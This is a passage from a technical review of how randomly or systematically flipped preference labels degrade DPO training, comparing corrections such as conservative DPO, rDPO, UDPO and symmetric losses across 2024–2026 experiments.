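Wrong labels are also hard to identify. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the lowest possible error rate for deciding whether one label is flipped, when the true margin Δ is known and both cases are equally likely beforehand. The rate is 1 / (1 + e^|Δ|), which is 12% at a margin of 2 and 38% at 0.5, because a flipped label on a close pair is hard to distinguish from an honest minority opinion.

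### When noise does little damage

Some datasets nevertheless tolerate a lot of noise. Im and Li, whose study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, work out when. They measure risk, R, which is 1 minus the reward accuracy on new pairs, and make four main assumptions:

- Each answer is a single token. One answer is better for half of the prompts, and the other answer for the rest.
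- The model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. The two kinds of prompt form two clusters, whose centres are an angle 2φ apart. The number γ measures how tight the clusters are.
- Each label flips independently with probability ε.
- Training is short and stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

For N training pairs and a large enough φ, their theorem states that if

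ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) √(log N / N) )

then, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²),

R ≤ c · e^(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

Here c is a constant, and O(…) includes another. If the clusters are tight and far apart and there are enough pairs, the model ranks almost every new pair correctly, even at flip rates not far below half. The bound depends heavily on how tight the clusters are. With d = 512, the exponential term is about 0.00004 at γ = 1/2 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8, where the bound guarantees almost nothing.

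Early in training, every margin is near zero, so every pair has a weight of about 0.5 and wrong labels don't yet get seven times the weight of correct ones. The model in effect draws a boundary between the average positions of the prompts with each label. Random flips multiply the distance between these averages by 1 − 2ε, but tilt the boundary only through sampling error. A slightly tilted boundary still separates the two clusters of prompts if the gap between them is wide, but puts many prompts on the wrong side if they nearly touch.

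More data reduces the harm from flipped labels. In Im and Li's analysis of less separated data, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. At that rate, training needs about 2.8 times as many pairs with 20% of labels flipped as with none, 6 times as many with 30%, and 25 times as many with 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound for a corrected version of DPO implies the same dependence on ε under different assumptions.

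The theorem's conditions are much too strict to hold in practice. The full version requires cos φ to be less than γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always below 0.2, so the cluster centres must be at least 157 degrees apart. It also requires tan φ to be no more than √(log N). Meeting both conditions takes more than 26 billion preference pairs. The theorem is therefore useful for the pattern it predicts, but evidence that real models follow that pattern has to come from experiments.

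### Experiments with three losses

Im and Li tested DPO alongside two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different formulas to the same margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as an alternative to DPO. The averaging argument above also works for these formulas, and the table shows the margin at which the net push is zero.

| Method | Loss for one pair | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
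|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(Δ) | No limit | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/2)² | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − Δ) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three keep the right order below 50%, so one would expect their reward accuracy to respond to random flips in a similar way.

Im and Li began with artificial data that fit their assumptions. They trained a simple linear model on 200 to 2,000 points in 512 dimensions, raised the flip rate ε from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. With tight clusters, accuracy hardly fell at low flip rates and then dropped almost in a straight line towards 50%. With looser clusters or smaller datasets, it began to fall at lower flip rates. At ε = 0.5, the expected accuracy has to be 50% by symmetry, because flipping every label produces a model with exactly the opposite preferences.

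They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B on two of Anthropic's persona datasets, which test whether a model agrees with statements that express a particular trait. One dataset was about a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other was about willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals with agents the model can't communicate with. They trained for two epochs (passes through the data) at β = 0.1, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5, and averaged 10 runs. The distance between the average representations of the two kinds of prompt was 5.1 in the safety dataset and 18.3 in the trade dataset. With all three losses, accuracy on the safety dataset soon began to fall almost linearly as the flip rate rose, while accuracy on the trade dataset held up until a higher flip rate.

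The same dataset can be well separated in one model and poorly separated in another:

| Model | Separation, safety dataset | Separation, trade dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The Instruct model withstood noise best on both datasets and the 3B model worst, as the theory predicts. But the models also differ in size and earlier training, so separation may not be the only cause. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and choosing a noise-resistant method if it is low. Measuring it takes little compute, but they give no threshold for low separation.

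When mistakes come from uncertainty, annotators also make fewer of them on clear pairs. In Im and Li's second noise model, ω sets how unsure the annotators are. An ω of about 3.7 produced 20% wrong labels in the safety dataset, while an ω of 7.9 produced only 5% in the trade dataset. So equally unsure annotators would make fewer mistakes on the trade dataset, and those mistakes would also do less harm to the model.

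### Errors with a pattern, and longer training

Both the margin ceiling and Im and Li's theorem assume that wrong labels are spread at random. Suppose instead that annotators tend to pick the shorter answer. In a set of 1,000 pairs, the better answer is the longer one in 250, and annotators mislabel 200 of those. The overall flip rate is 20%, which would put the safe ceiling at 1.39. But among those 250 pairs the flip rate is 80%, and the net push reaches zero at a margin of −1.39. A model that can tell the two groups apart, largely by comparing lengths, will learn to prefer the worse answer when the better one is longer, and more data with the same bias would reinforce that preference.

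Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when pairs have different flip probabilities, with the average in place of ε. That is reasonable if the probabilities are unrelated to content, but not for annotators like these. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests content-dependent noise by flipping labels to create a "shorter is better" bias. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO built to withstand noise, did worse than plain DPO. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* argues that some uneven errors are easier to handle, because asymmetric noise can be treated as symmetric if reward modelling is viewed as a classification problem.

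The theorem also covers only the early steps of training, when all pairs have similar weights. Wrong labels do most harm later, when margins have grown and the sevenfold push and the memorising of single pairs occur. Im and Li fine-tuned for two epochs, which goes somewhat beyond the theory, but their persona answers were at most six tokens long, and they measured only whether the model ranked fixed answers correctly. A chat model writes hundreds of tokens, and its reward accuracy is a poor predictor of its win rate.

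## How much performance is lost as the share of wrong labels rises?

Plain DPO works fairly well with a few wrong labels but badly with many. In 2026 experiments on two small models, swapping 20% of the labels lowered its win rate by 5 to 9 points, and swapping 40% lowered it by 16 to 19. On a third model, swapping 30% lowered it by only 2.4 points, but DPO had achieved little on that model to begin with.

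### The first systematic test

A real dataset contains an unknown share of wrong labels, so researchers cannot set that share exactly. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) therefore treated the preferences of a "gold" reward model as correct. They trained this 11-billion-parameter model on human preferences. A much smaller language model, T5-Large, generated eight answers to each prompt, and the gold model labelled them in pairs. Gao and colleagues then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained T5-Large on the resulting data with DPO, and used the gold model to compare its new answers with those of the starting model. They repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and helpful dialogue (part of HH-RLHF).

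When fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time at a 45% flip rate, but at 50% training made the model worse.

The shape of this curve makes sense if you count how many more labels are correct than wrong. In every hundred labels, that surplus is 60 at a flip rate of 20%, 40 at 30%, 20 at 40% and zero at 50%, so a 10-point rise removes a third of the surplus when it starts from 20% and all of it when it starts from 40%. The model can't learn a preference from random labels, but each one still moves it away from an already decent starting point, which is probably why the win rate ended up below 50%.

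Some of the steepness may come from measuring performance by win rate. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, a language model whose answers lead by 3 units of reward wins 95% of comparisons. A lead of 2 gives 88%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and no lead gives 50%. Losing one unit of reward therefore lowers the win rate by 7 points when the lead starts at 3, but by 23 points when it starts at 1.

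The gold model both labelled the data and judged the results. This makes the flip rate exact, but the win rate measures agreement with one reward model rather than human approval.

### Plain DPO in the 2026 tests

More recent experiments flip labels in existing preference datasets. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels mark the safer answer. They used GPT-4.1 mini to compare the model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers, and two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard, to count unsafe answers. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, with GPT-5 as judge. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) used the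 same two datasets but compared every other method with plain DPO at the same flip rate, so their results rank the methods without showing how far plain DPO's performance fell.

The table gives plain DPO's results in percent. The last column is the change from no added flips to the highest flip rate, calculated before rounding.

| Study | Model and data | Metric | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Change |
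|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Win rate against the chosen answer | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | – | −2.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Unsafe answers, MD-Judge | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 | – | +11.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Unsafe answers, Nemotron | 19.2 | 17.4 | 23.9 | 25.2 | – | +6.0 |
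| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, HH-RLHF | Win rate against the starting model | 85.4 | – | 80.4 | – | 69.8 | −15.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | Win rate against the starting model | 72.2 | – | 64.6 | – | 56.1 | −16.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, HH-RLHF | Win rate against the starting model | 75.4 | – | 68.2 | – | 58.2 | −17.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, TL;DR | Win rate against the starting model | 73.9 | – | 65.4 | – | 54.5 | −19.4 |
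| Qu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, HH-RLHF and TL;DR | Win rate against plain DPO | – | – | – | – | – | Not measured |

Pythia's win rate barely changed. With 2,989 test pairs, chance alone could produce a difference of 2.4 points, and the small rise at 10% is well within that range. The increase in unsafe answers, as measured by either classifier, is too large to attribute to chance.

All three papers propose a replacement for DPO, so the researchers had little reason to get the best results from DPO itself. Wang and colleagues tuned the extra parameters in rival methods, but plain DPO has none, and they trained it for the same three epochs as the rest. A developer who monitored the win rate and stopped training early might well lose less performance. The judging seems sound, though. For Qwen on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, three people compared answers to 100 prompts and gave plain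 DPO a win rate of 62.6%, while GPT-5 gave it 62.0% on the same test.

### How much of the benefit disappears

A drop in points is hard to interpret without knowing how many points training had added. Pythia's win rate was 40.2% before preference training, and DPO added only 4 points with the original labels and 1.6 with 30% of labels flipped. For Wang and colleagues' tests, the natural baseline is 50%, where the trained model is no better than the starting model.

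| Test | Gain with no added flips (points) | Share of gain lost at 20% | Share lost at the highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, win rate | 4.1 | 26% | 60% (at 30%) |
| Pythia, MD-Judge | 16.2 | 57% | 74% (at 30%) |
| Pythia, Nemotron | 7.8 | 61% | 77% (at 30%) |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | 35.4 | 14% | 44% (at 40%) |
| Llama, TL;DR | 22.2 | 34% | 73% (at 40%) |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 25.4 | 28% | 68% (at 40%) |
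| Qwen, TL;DR | 23.9 | 36% | 81% (at 40%) |

Pythia was not robust to flipped labels in terms of the share of its safety gain that it lost. As measured by MD-Judge, it lost nearly three quarters of that gain with 30% of labels flipped, while Llama on HH-RLHF kept more than half of its gain with 40% flipped.

Early in training, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the average update in the right direction by 1 − 2ε. If the gain from training shrank in proportion, it would fall by 40% at a flip rate of 20% and by 80% at 40%. The gain mostly fell by less than this in Wang and colleagues' four tests, but the gain in Pythia's safety scores fell by more. The proportional rule gives a reasonable but rough first estimate for a developer who knows the gain from training on clean labels.

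### Mistakes on close pairs

Swapping labels at random only crudely imitates human error, so Gao and colleagues also tested two other kinds of noise. In one, the chance of a wrong label rose as the gold rewards of the two answers got closer, as in Im and Li's model of uncertain annotators. In the other, they added random errors to the gold rewards before comparing them, to imitate a poor reward model. At the same overall noise rate, all three kinds lowered performance by about the same amount.

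Wang and colleagues found much the same with Qwen on HH-RLHF. They scored the pairs with an ordinary reward model and flipped labels more often where the scores were close. With these flips, plain DPO's win rate was 68.7% at an average flip rate of 20% and 56.4% at 40%. With random flips, it was 68.2% and 58.2%. With 1,000 test prompts, the differences between the two kinds of flips are too small to mean much.

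It is a little surprising that swapped labels on near-ties are no less harmful than other wrong labels, since they teach the model little that is wrong. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the rate of noise matters and the type doesn't is too broad, because none of these experiments included annotators with a consistent habit, such as always favouring the shorter answer. Such a habit can do more harm than the overall flip rate suggests.

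### Reward models under the same flips

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggested that RLHF should lose less performance than DPO because its reward model underfits the data. Wang and colleagues provide a partial test. They trained ordinary reward models on the same flipped labels, had the starting model write 20 answers to each prompt, and used each reward model to pick one. GPT-5 then compared that answer with the starting model's usual output.

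| Model and data | Reward model, 0% | 20% | 40% | Drop at 40% | DPO's drop at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HH-RLHF | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama, TL;DR | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, TL;DR | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 18.0 | 19.4 |

Llama, the larger model, seemed to tolerate wrong labels better with reward models than with DPO. With 20% of labels flipped, its reward models lost only 2 to 3 points, while DPO lost 5 to 8. Qwen's results don't clearly favour either method, and its HH-RLHF reward model picked answers that were worse than the usual output.

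Reinforcement learning demands more of a reward model than picking from 20 finished answers does, because it keeps changing the language model to raise its score. Wang and colleagues ran one full RLHF loop with Qwen on HH-RLHF, using the GRPO algorithm, which scores several answers to a prompt against each other. The win rate fell from 55.0% with no added flips to 54.0% at 20% and 48.5% at 40%. DPO's win rate dropped more but was higher at every flip rate, and at 40% the RLHF model was slightly worse than before training. They generated only two answers per prompt during training, which may explain why RLHF gained so little even without added flips.

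### Treating labels as uncertain

Conservative DPO, an early variant, tries to limit the damage by assuming that every label has some chance of being wrong and aiming for a limited margin instead of an ever larger one. In the 2026 tests it did not really improve on plain DPO, even though Wang and colleagues tuned the assumed error rate separately for each flip rate. Of the eight comparisons with added flips, it won four by 1 to 2 points each and lost four by up to 4.9. On Pythia its win rate stayed within a point of plain DPO's, and MD-Judge flagged more of its answers as unsafe at every flip rate.

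Qu and colleagues found that conservative DPO lost to plain DPO more often than it won on both datasets, with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. On TL;DR with 20% flipped, it won 14% of comparisons, lost 36% and tied the rest.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces each yes-or-no label with a soft label p̂, an estimate between 0.5 and 1 of how likely people are to prefer the better answer. It multiplies the DPO margin by 2p̂ − 1, so near-ties have little effect on training. A language model, PaLM 2-L, produced the soft labels. Conservative DPO can also use soft labels, but it did poorly when most of them reflected only moderate confidence.

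Suppose a pair has a soft label of 0.55 and the model has already reached a margin Δ of 2. Conservative DPO trains σ(Δ) towards 0.55, but σ(2) is 0.88, so it pushes the margin down with a strength of 0.33. The geometric method pushes the margin up with a strength of only 0.045. Conservative DPO's push is about seven times as strong, even though a near-tie is a poor reason to change the model at all.

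The study illustrates the consequence with a toy problem of 100 possible answers and a linear reward, where the training data cluster around answers 20 and 70. Conservative DPO reproduced the pattern in the data accurately, so its most likely answer had a low reward. Plain DPO fitted the data less well but moved probability towards high-reward answers. These results show the same gap between reward accuracy and win rate.

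Stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, was no more successful. Gao and colleagues raised β, which should limit the damage from each flipped pair, but this generally didn't help and lowered the win rate in some of the TL;DR tests. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results significantly worse.

### Why the drops differ so much

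Differences in metrics account for part of the spread. Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared the trained model with its own starting point, which is easy to beat. Liu and colleagues compared Pythia with the dataset's chosen answers, which are harder to beat. Two measures of the same thing can also disagree. Without added flips, MD-Judge rated 57% of Pythia's answers unsafe, while Nemotron rated only 19% unsafe. At 10% flips, Pythia's unsafe rate rose under one classifier and fell under the other.

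The choice of model also affects how much performance can be lost. Without added label flips, DPO cut the share of answers that MD-Judge rated unsafe from 67% to 11% for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 73% to 57% for Pythia. Liu and colleagues ran the flip test only on Pythia, which had far less improvement to lose than Llama.

Noise already in the data hides some of the damage. Wang and colleagues warn that their 0% setting is not free of wrong labels, and Gao and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 21% to 27% for reward-model labels on TL;DR and 19% to 37% for human labels on a chat benchmark. If a share ε₀ of the labels is wrong to begin with and an experimenter flips a random share f, some of the new flips correct old mistakes, and the true flip rate becomes

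ε = ε₀ + f − 2ε₀f

If ε₀ is 25%, flipping 20% of the labels gives a true error rate of 35%, and flipping 40% gives 45%. Wang and colleagues' average loss of 17 points would then come from a real increase in noise of only 20 points. Any loss from the first 25 points would be hidden, because DPO's "clean" result would already include it. Gao and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this problem, since their gold model defines which labels are correct.

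Training length differed too. Liu and colleagues trained for one epoch, while Wang and colleagues trained their small models for three epochs at ten times the learning rate, which gives a model more time to learn from correct labels and to memorise wrong ones. When Liu and colleagues ran plain DPO for three epochs as a diagnostic, a small group of pairs came to dominate the updates, and reward accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving or fell. Neither group varied training length and flip rate together, so it is unknown how many of the lost points come from the extra epochs.

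Separation is another likely cause. Im and Li linked it to noise tolerance, but the 2026 flip tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF and TL;DR didn't measure it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, both models lost a larger share of their gain on TL;DR than on HH-RLHF, which could reflect worse separation. But they also set β to 0.5 for TL;DR and 0.1 for HH-RLHF, which may also have contributed.

### The languages of the tests

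HH-RLHF and TL;DR are English datasets, so the results of Gao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues are all for English. Qu and colleagues translated prompts into Chinese, but only to reword the English prompts by translating them back. Liu and colleagues describe PKU-SafeRLHF as bilingual without naming the languages, and they give one combined score for each flip rate. They leave broader tests across languages to future work. For a developer with Hindi or Korean preference pairs, the drops in these tables are at best a rough guide, and it is safer to flip a known share of their own labels and measure the win rate again.

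## Can the loss be corrected for a known share of wrong labels?

If labels flip at random and a developer knows the flip rate ε, a small change to the DPO loss cancels out the effect of the wrong labels on average. The change makes training less stable, and in practice the developer has to guess the rate. Newer losses need only an upper limit on the rate, or no rate at all, but they discard information about how strong each preference is.

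### Conservative DPO and robust DPO

Write L(Δ) for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, −log σ(Δ). The loss on the same pair with its labels swapped is then L(−Δ). Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, mixes the two:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) L(Δ) + ε L(−Δ)

This is label smoothing, an old technique for training classifiers. The model trains towards a probability of 1 − ε that the label is right instead of 1, as *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) explains. Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

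L_rDPO = [(1 − ε) L(Δ) − ε L(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

A pair with a true margin of 2 has a DPO loss of 0.127 when labelled correctly and 2.127 when the labels are swapped. At a flip rate of 20%, the rDPO loss for the correctly labelled pair is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127) / 0.6, or −0.540.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average at 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 |
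| Conservative DPO | 0.527 | 1.727 | 0.767 |
| rDPO | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.127 |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average rDPO loss equals the clean-label loss at every margin, so the average update is also the same as it would be with clean labels.

Conservative DPO moves the average loss further from the clean loss, because it smooths labels that the flips have already made less certain. On pairs where all careful annotators agree, smoothing lowers the target probability from 1 to 0.8, and the flips lower it again to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The margin then stops growing at 0.75, compared with 1.39 under plain DPO. Smoothing does limit memorising, since a model that memorises one flipped pair stops at a margin of 1.39 in the wrong direction, while plain DPO sets no limit. These opposing effects probably explain why conservative DPO did no better than plain DPO in the flip tests.

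Some later papers print the conservative formula under the name rDPO. For example, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives it with a plus sign and no division by 1 − 2ε. The paper reports that "rDPO" scored 47.8% against plain DPO's 46.8% on a chat benchmark with Llama 3 8B, but given the printed formula, it is unclear which method was tested. Developers can check which loss an implementation uses by looking at its values. At ε = 0.2, the conservative loss never falls below 0.50, while the rDPO loss becomes negative on pairs that the model confidently ranks in the labelled order.

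### The price of an exact correction

At a flip rate of 20%, the two rDPO values in the example, −0.540 and 2.794, average 0.127, but their standard deviation is 1.3. At 40%, the standard deviation would be 4.9. Training has to average over many pairs before this variation cancels.

Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of flipped labels. The bound is 1.7 times as large with 20% of labels flipped as with clean labels, and 5 times as large with 40% flipped. It shrinks to zero with more data only for a simplified model in which an answer's log-probability depends almost linearly on the parameters. For a full neural network, part of the bound remains no matter how many preference pairs there are.

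The rDPO gradient has a second drawback. Each pair's weight is the plain DPO weight plus a constant:

weight = σ(−Δ) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

The constant is 0.33 when 20% of labels are flipped and 2 when 40% are. Under plain DPO, a pair that the model has learned well soon stops affecting training. Under rDPO, its weight in the gradient never falls below the constant, however large its margin. This does no harm if the model treats similar pairs alike, because the extra updates from correct and flipped labels offset each other as intended. But if the model memorises individual pairs, it can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the margin between the two answers, whether or not the label is right.

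Small batches cause a similar problem. In a batch of 16 pairs with a flip rate of 20%, about three labels are wrong on average, but roughly one batch in twelve contains six or more. In Liu and colleagues' safety tests, rDPO slowed the decline caused by added flips, but performance still fell noticeably at higher flip rates. They argue that correcting for noise across the whole dataset is not enough when wrong labels disturb individual updates.

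### Does rDPO work in practice?

Chowdhury and colleagues had their clearest success in a test that suits the theory. GPT-2 Large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in reward, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. The same correction also improved PPO, which reached 0.78 with the ordinary reward model and 0.94 with the corrected one.

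Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, found no benefit from rDPO when they gave it the exact share of labels they had flipped. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO's win rate was 79.7% on HH-RLHF and 55.2% on UltraFeedback, compared with 79.6% and 55.5% for plain DPO.

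Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments, rDPO beat plain DPO in all twelve comparisons, by 10 to 21 points with 40% of labels flipped. Training length is a likely reason for the disagreement. Nishimori and colleagues trained for one epoch on 20,000 pairs, while Wang and colleagues trained for three epochs. While all margins are near zero, each method weights all pairs equally, so the two differ only in the size of their updates, and common optimisers largely cancel such differences. The methods diverge once margins have grown. A smaller problem is that the rate Nishimori and colleagues supplied counted only the flips they had added, although HH-RLHF already contained wrong labels.

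### The Unbiased Alignment loss

Wang and colleagues' correction, which they call Unbiased DPO (UDPO), keeps the pushes from growing out of hand. If the model gives the chosen answer a true preference probability of σ(Δ), the probability of seeing that label after random flips is (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ). Training the model to predict the flipped labels it actually sees, and dropping a constant, gives

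L = −log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = ε / (1 − ε)

An estimated flip rate of 20% gives a = 0.25, and 40% gives a = 0.67. At a = 0 the formula is plain DPO. Wang and colleagues instead express the margin a model would learn from noisy labels as a function of the margin it would learn from clean ones, and put that expression into the DPO loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same loss in 2024, apart from the constant, and rejected it as biased. It is a biased estimate of the clean loss, because its average value differs from that loss. But when ε is correct, both losses are lowest at the same margins, which are what training aims to find.

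The next table gives the weight of a pair at different recorded margins, with ε = 0.2. If the model has learned a pair correctly but the pair's label is flipped, the margin is negative and the pair appears on the left. A negative weight means that training reduces the margin.

| Method | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.798 | 0.681 | 0.300 | −0.081 | −0.198 |
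| rDPO | 1.331 | 1.214 | 0.833 | 0.453 | 0.336 |
| UDPO | 0.007 | 0.232 | 0.300 | 0.086 | 0.002 |

At a true margin of 2, a flipped label pushes 7.4 times as hard as a correct one under plain DPO, but only 2.7 times as hard under rDPO or UDPO. These two methods always give the same ratio, and it never exceeds (1 − ε)/ε, which is 4 here. Since there are four correct labels for every flipped one, the combined push from the correct labels is always stronger. Unlike rDPO's weights, UDPO's fall to almost zero when the margin is large in either direction, so a pair that strongly contradicts the model hardly affects it. This protects against wrong labels, but when the model is badly mistaken, it also learns slowly from correct ones.

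Wang and colleagues prove that if the true flip rate is at or below the estimate, the best solution is the same as for clean labels, so overestimating the rate does not change that solution. They also prove that the loss is classification-calibrated, which means that a model with the lowest possible expected loss ranks each pair in the order that most labels support.

Their result about overestimates assumes that everyone prefers the better answer. On questions where people disagree, overestimating the flip rate keeps the answers in the correct order but exaggerates the majority view. Suppose 73% of people prefer one answer and no labels are flipped. A developer who assumes 20% flips will train the model towards a probability of 88% instead of 73%, and a margin of 2 instead of 1. With a = 0.8, the setting Wang and colleagues recommend, the assumed flip rate is 44%, and the best solution treats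 any majority above 56% as unanimous.

The following table shows how many points of win rate each method gained over plain DPO in Wang and colleagues' tests.

| Model and data | rDPO, 0% flips | rDPO, 20% | rDPO, 40% | UDPO, 0% | UDPO, 20% | UDPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HH-RLHF | 2.6 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 13.7 | 18.9 | 21.2 | 14.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 |
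| Qwen3 1.7B, HH-RLHF | 3.4 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TL;DR | 10.4 | 7.0 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 17.6 | 16.8 |

UDPO also gained 4 to 9 points on UltraFeedback with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Only part of these large gains comes from correcting labels. On TL;DR with no added flips, Llama reached 86.3% with UDPO and 86.5% with IPO, which aims for a limited margin and doesn't account for flips. Plain DPO reached 72.2%, probably in large part because it overfits badly in three epochs. UDPO's gain grew by 6 to 10 points as the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%, which is better evidence that the correction itself helps.

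On 100 prompts, with Qwen and 40% of labels flipped, UDPO beat plain DPO by 5 points under human judges and by 9 points under GPT-5. A rescaled version, α-UDPO, gained about 6 points under both. The rescaling makes up for UDPO's small updates. At a = 0.8 the largest possible weight is only 0.056, so α-UDPO multiplies the loss by about 18.

### Symmetric losses

Another approach is to pick a loss that random flips can't distort. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) equals the same constant K at every margin. With a share ε of labels flipped, the average loss is then

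(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) + ε ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(Δ) + εK

A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the flipped label add up to the same number at every margin. With such a loss, flipped labels shrink the expected loss and add a constant, but neither change moves the point where it is lowest, so the developer doesn't need to know ε, the share of wrong labels. Plain DPO isn't symmetric, since its two losses add up to 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 2.25 at a margin of 2.

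Nishimori and colleagues apply such losses to the DPO margin and call the method SymPO. One loss they use is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ), for which K is 1. The UDPO loss takes this shape when a approaches 1.

They also treat asymmetric noise, where the error rate depends on which answer is better. Suppose answer 1 is better in 80% of pairs and always gets the right label, but when answer 2 is better, half of the labels are wrong. The order in which a dataset lists two answers is arbitrary. Swapping the order also swaps the label and reverses the sign of the margin, so the loss stays the same. A developer could therefore swap the order in a random half of the pairs, which would spread the errors evenly over both positions at an overall rate of

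0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

The swap doesn't need to happen, because the loss is the same with or without it. Asymmetric noise thus becomes symmetric noise at the average rate.

Correcting the loss works for a bias towards a position, but it does not change which pairs are mislabelled. Nishimori and colleagues' example of asymmetric noise is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to an older model's. Such an annotator's labels contain no information about when the older model did better, and no choice of loss can supply it. The theory requires both error rates to be below one half and the errors to be independent of an answer's content. Nishimori and colleagues name the second condition as a limitation.

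With unlimited data, a symmetric loss provably ranks the answers in the right order and produces a model with a higher true reward than the reference model. However, it does not recover the sizes of the rewards. Under the sigmoid loss, even a 55% majority of labels for one answer pushes the reward margin up without limit.

In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counted as better, flipping 40% of the labels cut reward accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the DPO-style loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric. Symmetry alone doesn't ensure high accuracy, though. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − Δ, is also symmetric, but it reached only 77.7% even without flipped labels.

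The gains in language models were smaller. With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss had win rates of 82.1% on HH-RLHF and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, 2.5 and 5.2 points above plain DPO. It already led by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no added flips, so again only part of the gain comes from tolerating noise. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, claims only that SymPO is competitive with or better than other robust methods when noise is high.

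### Estimating the flip rate

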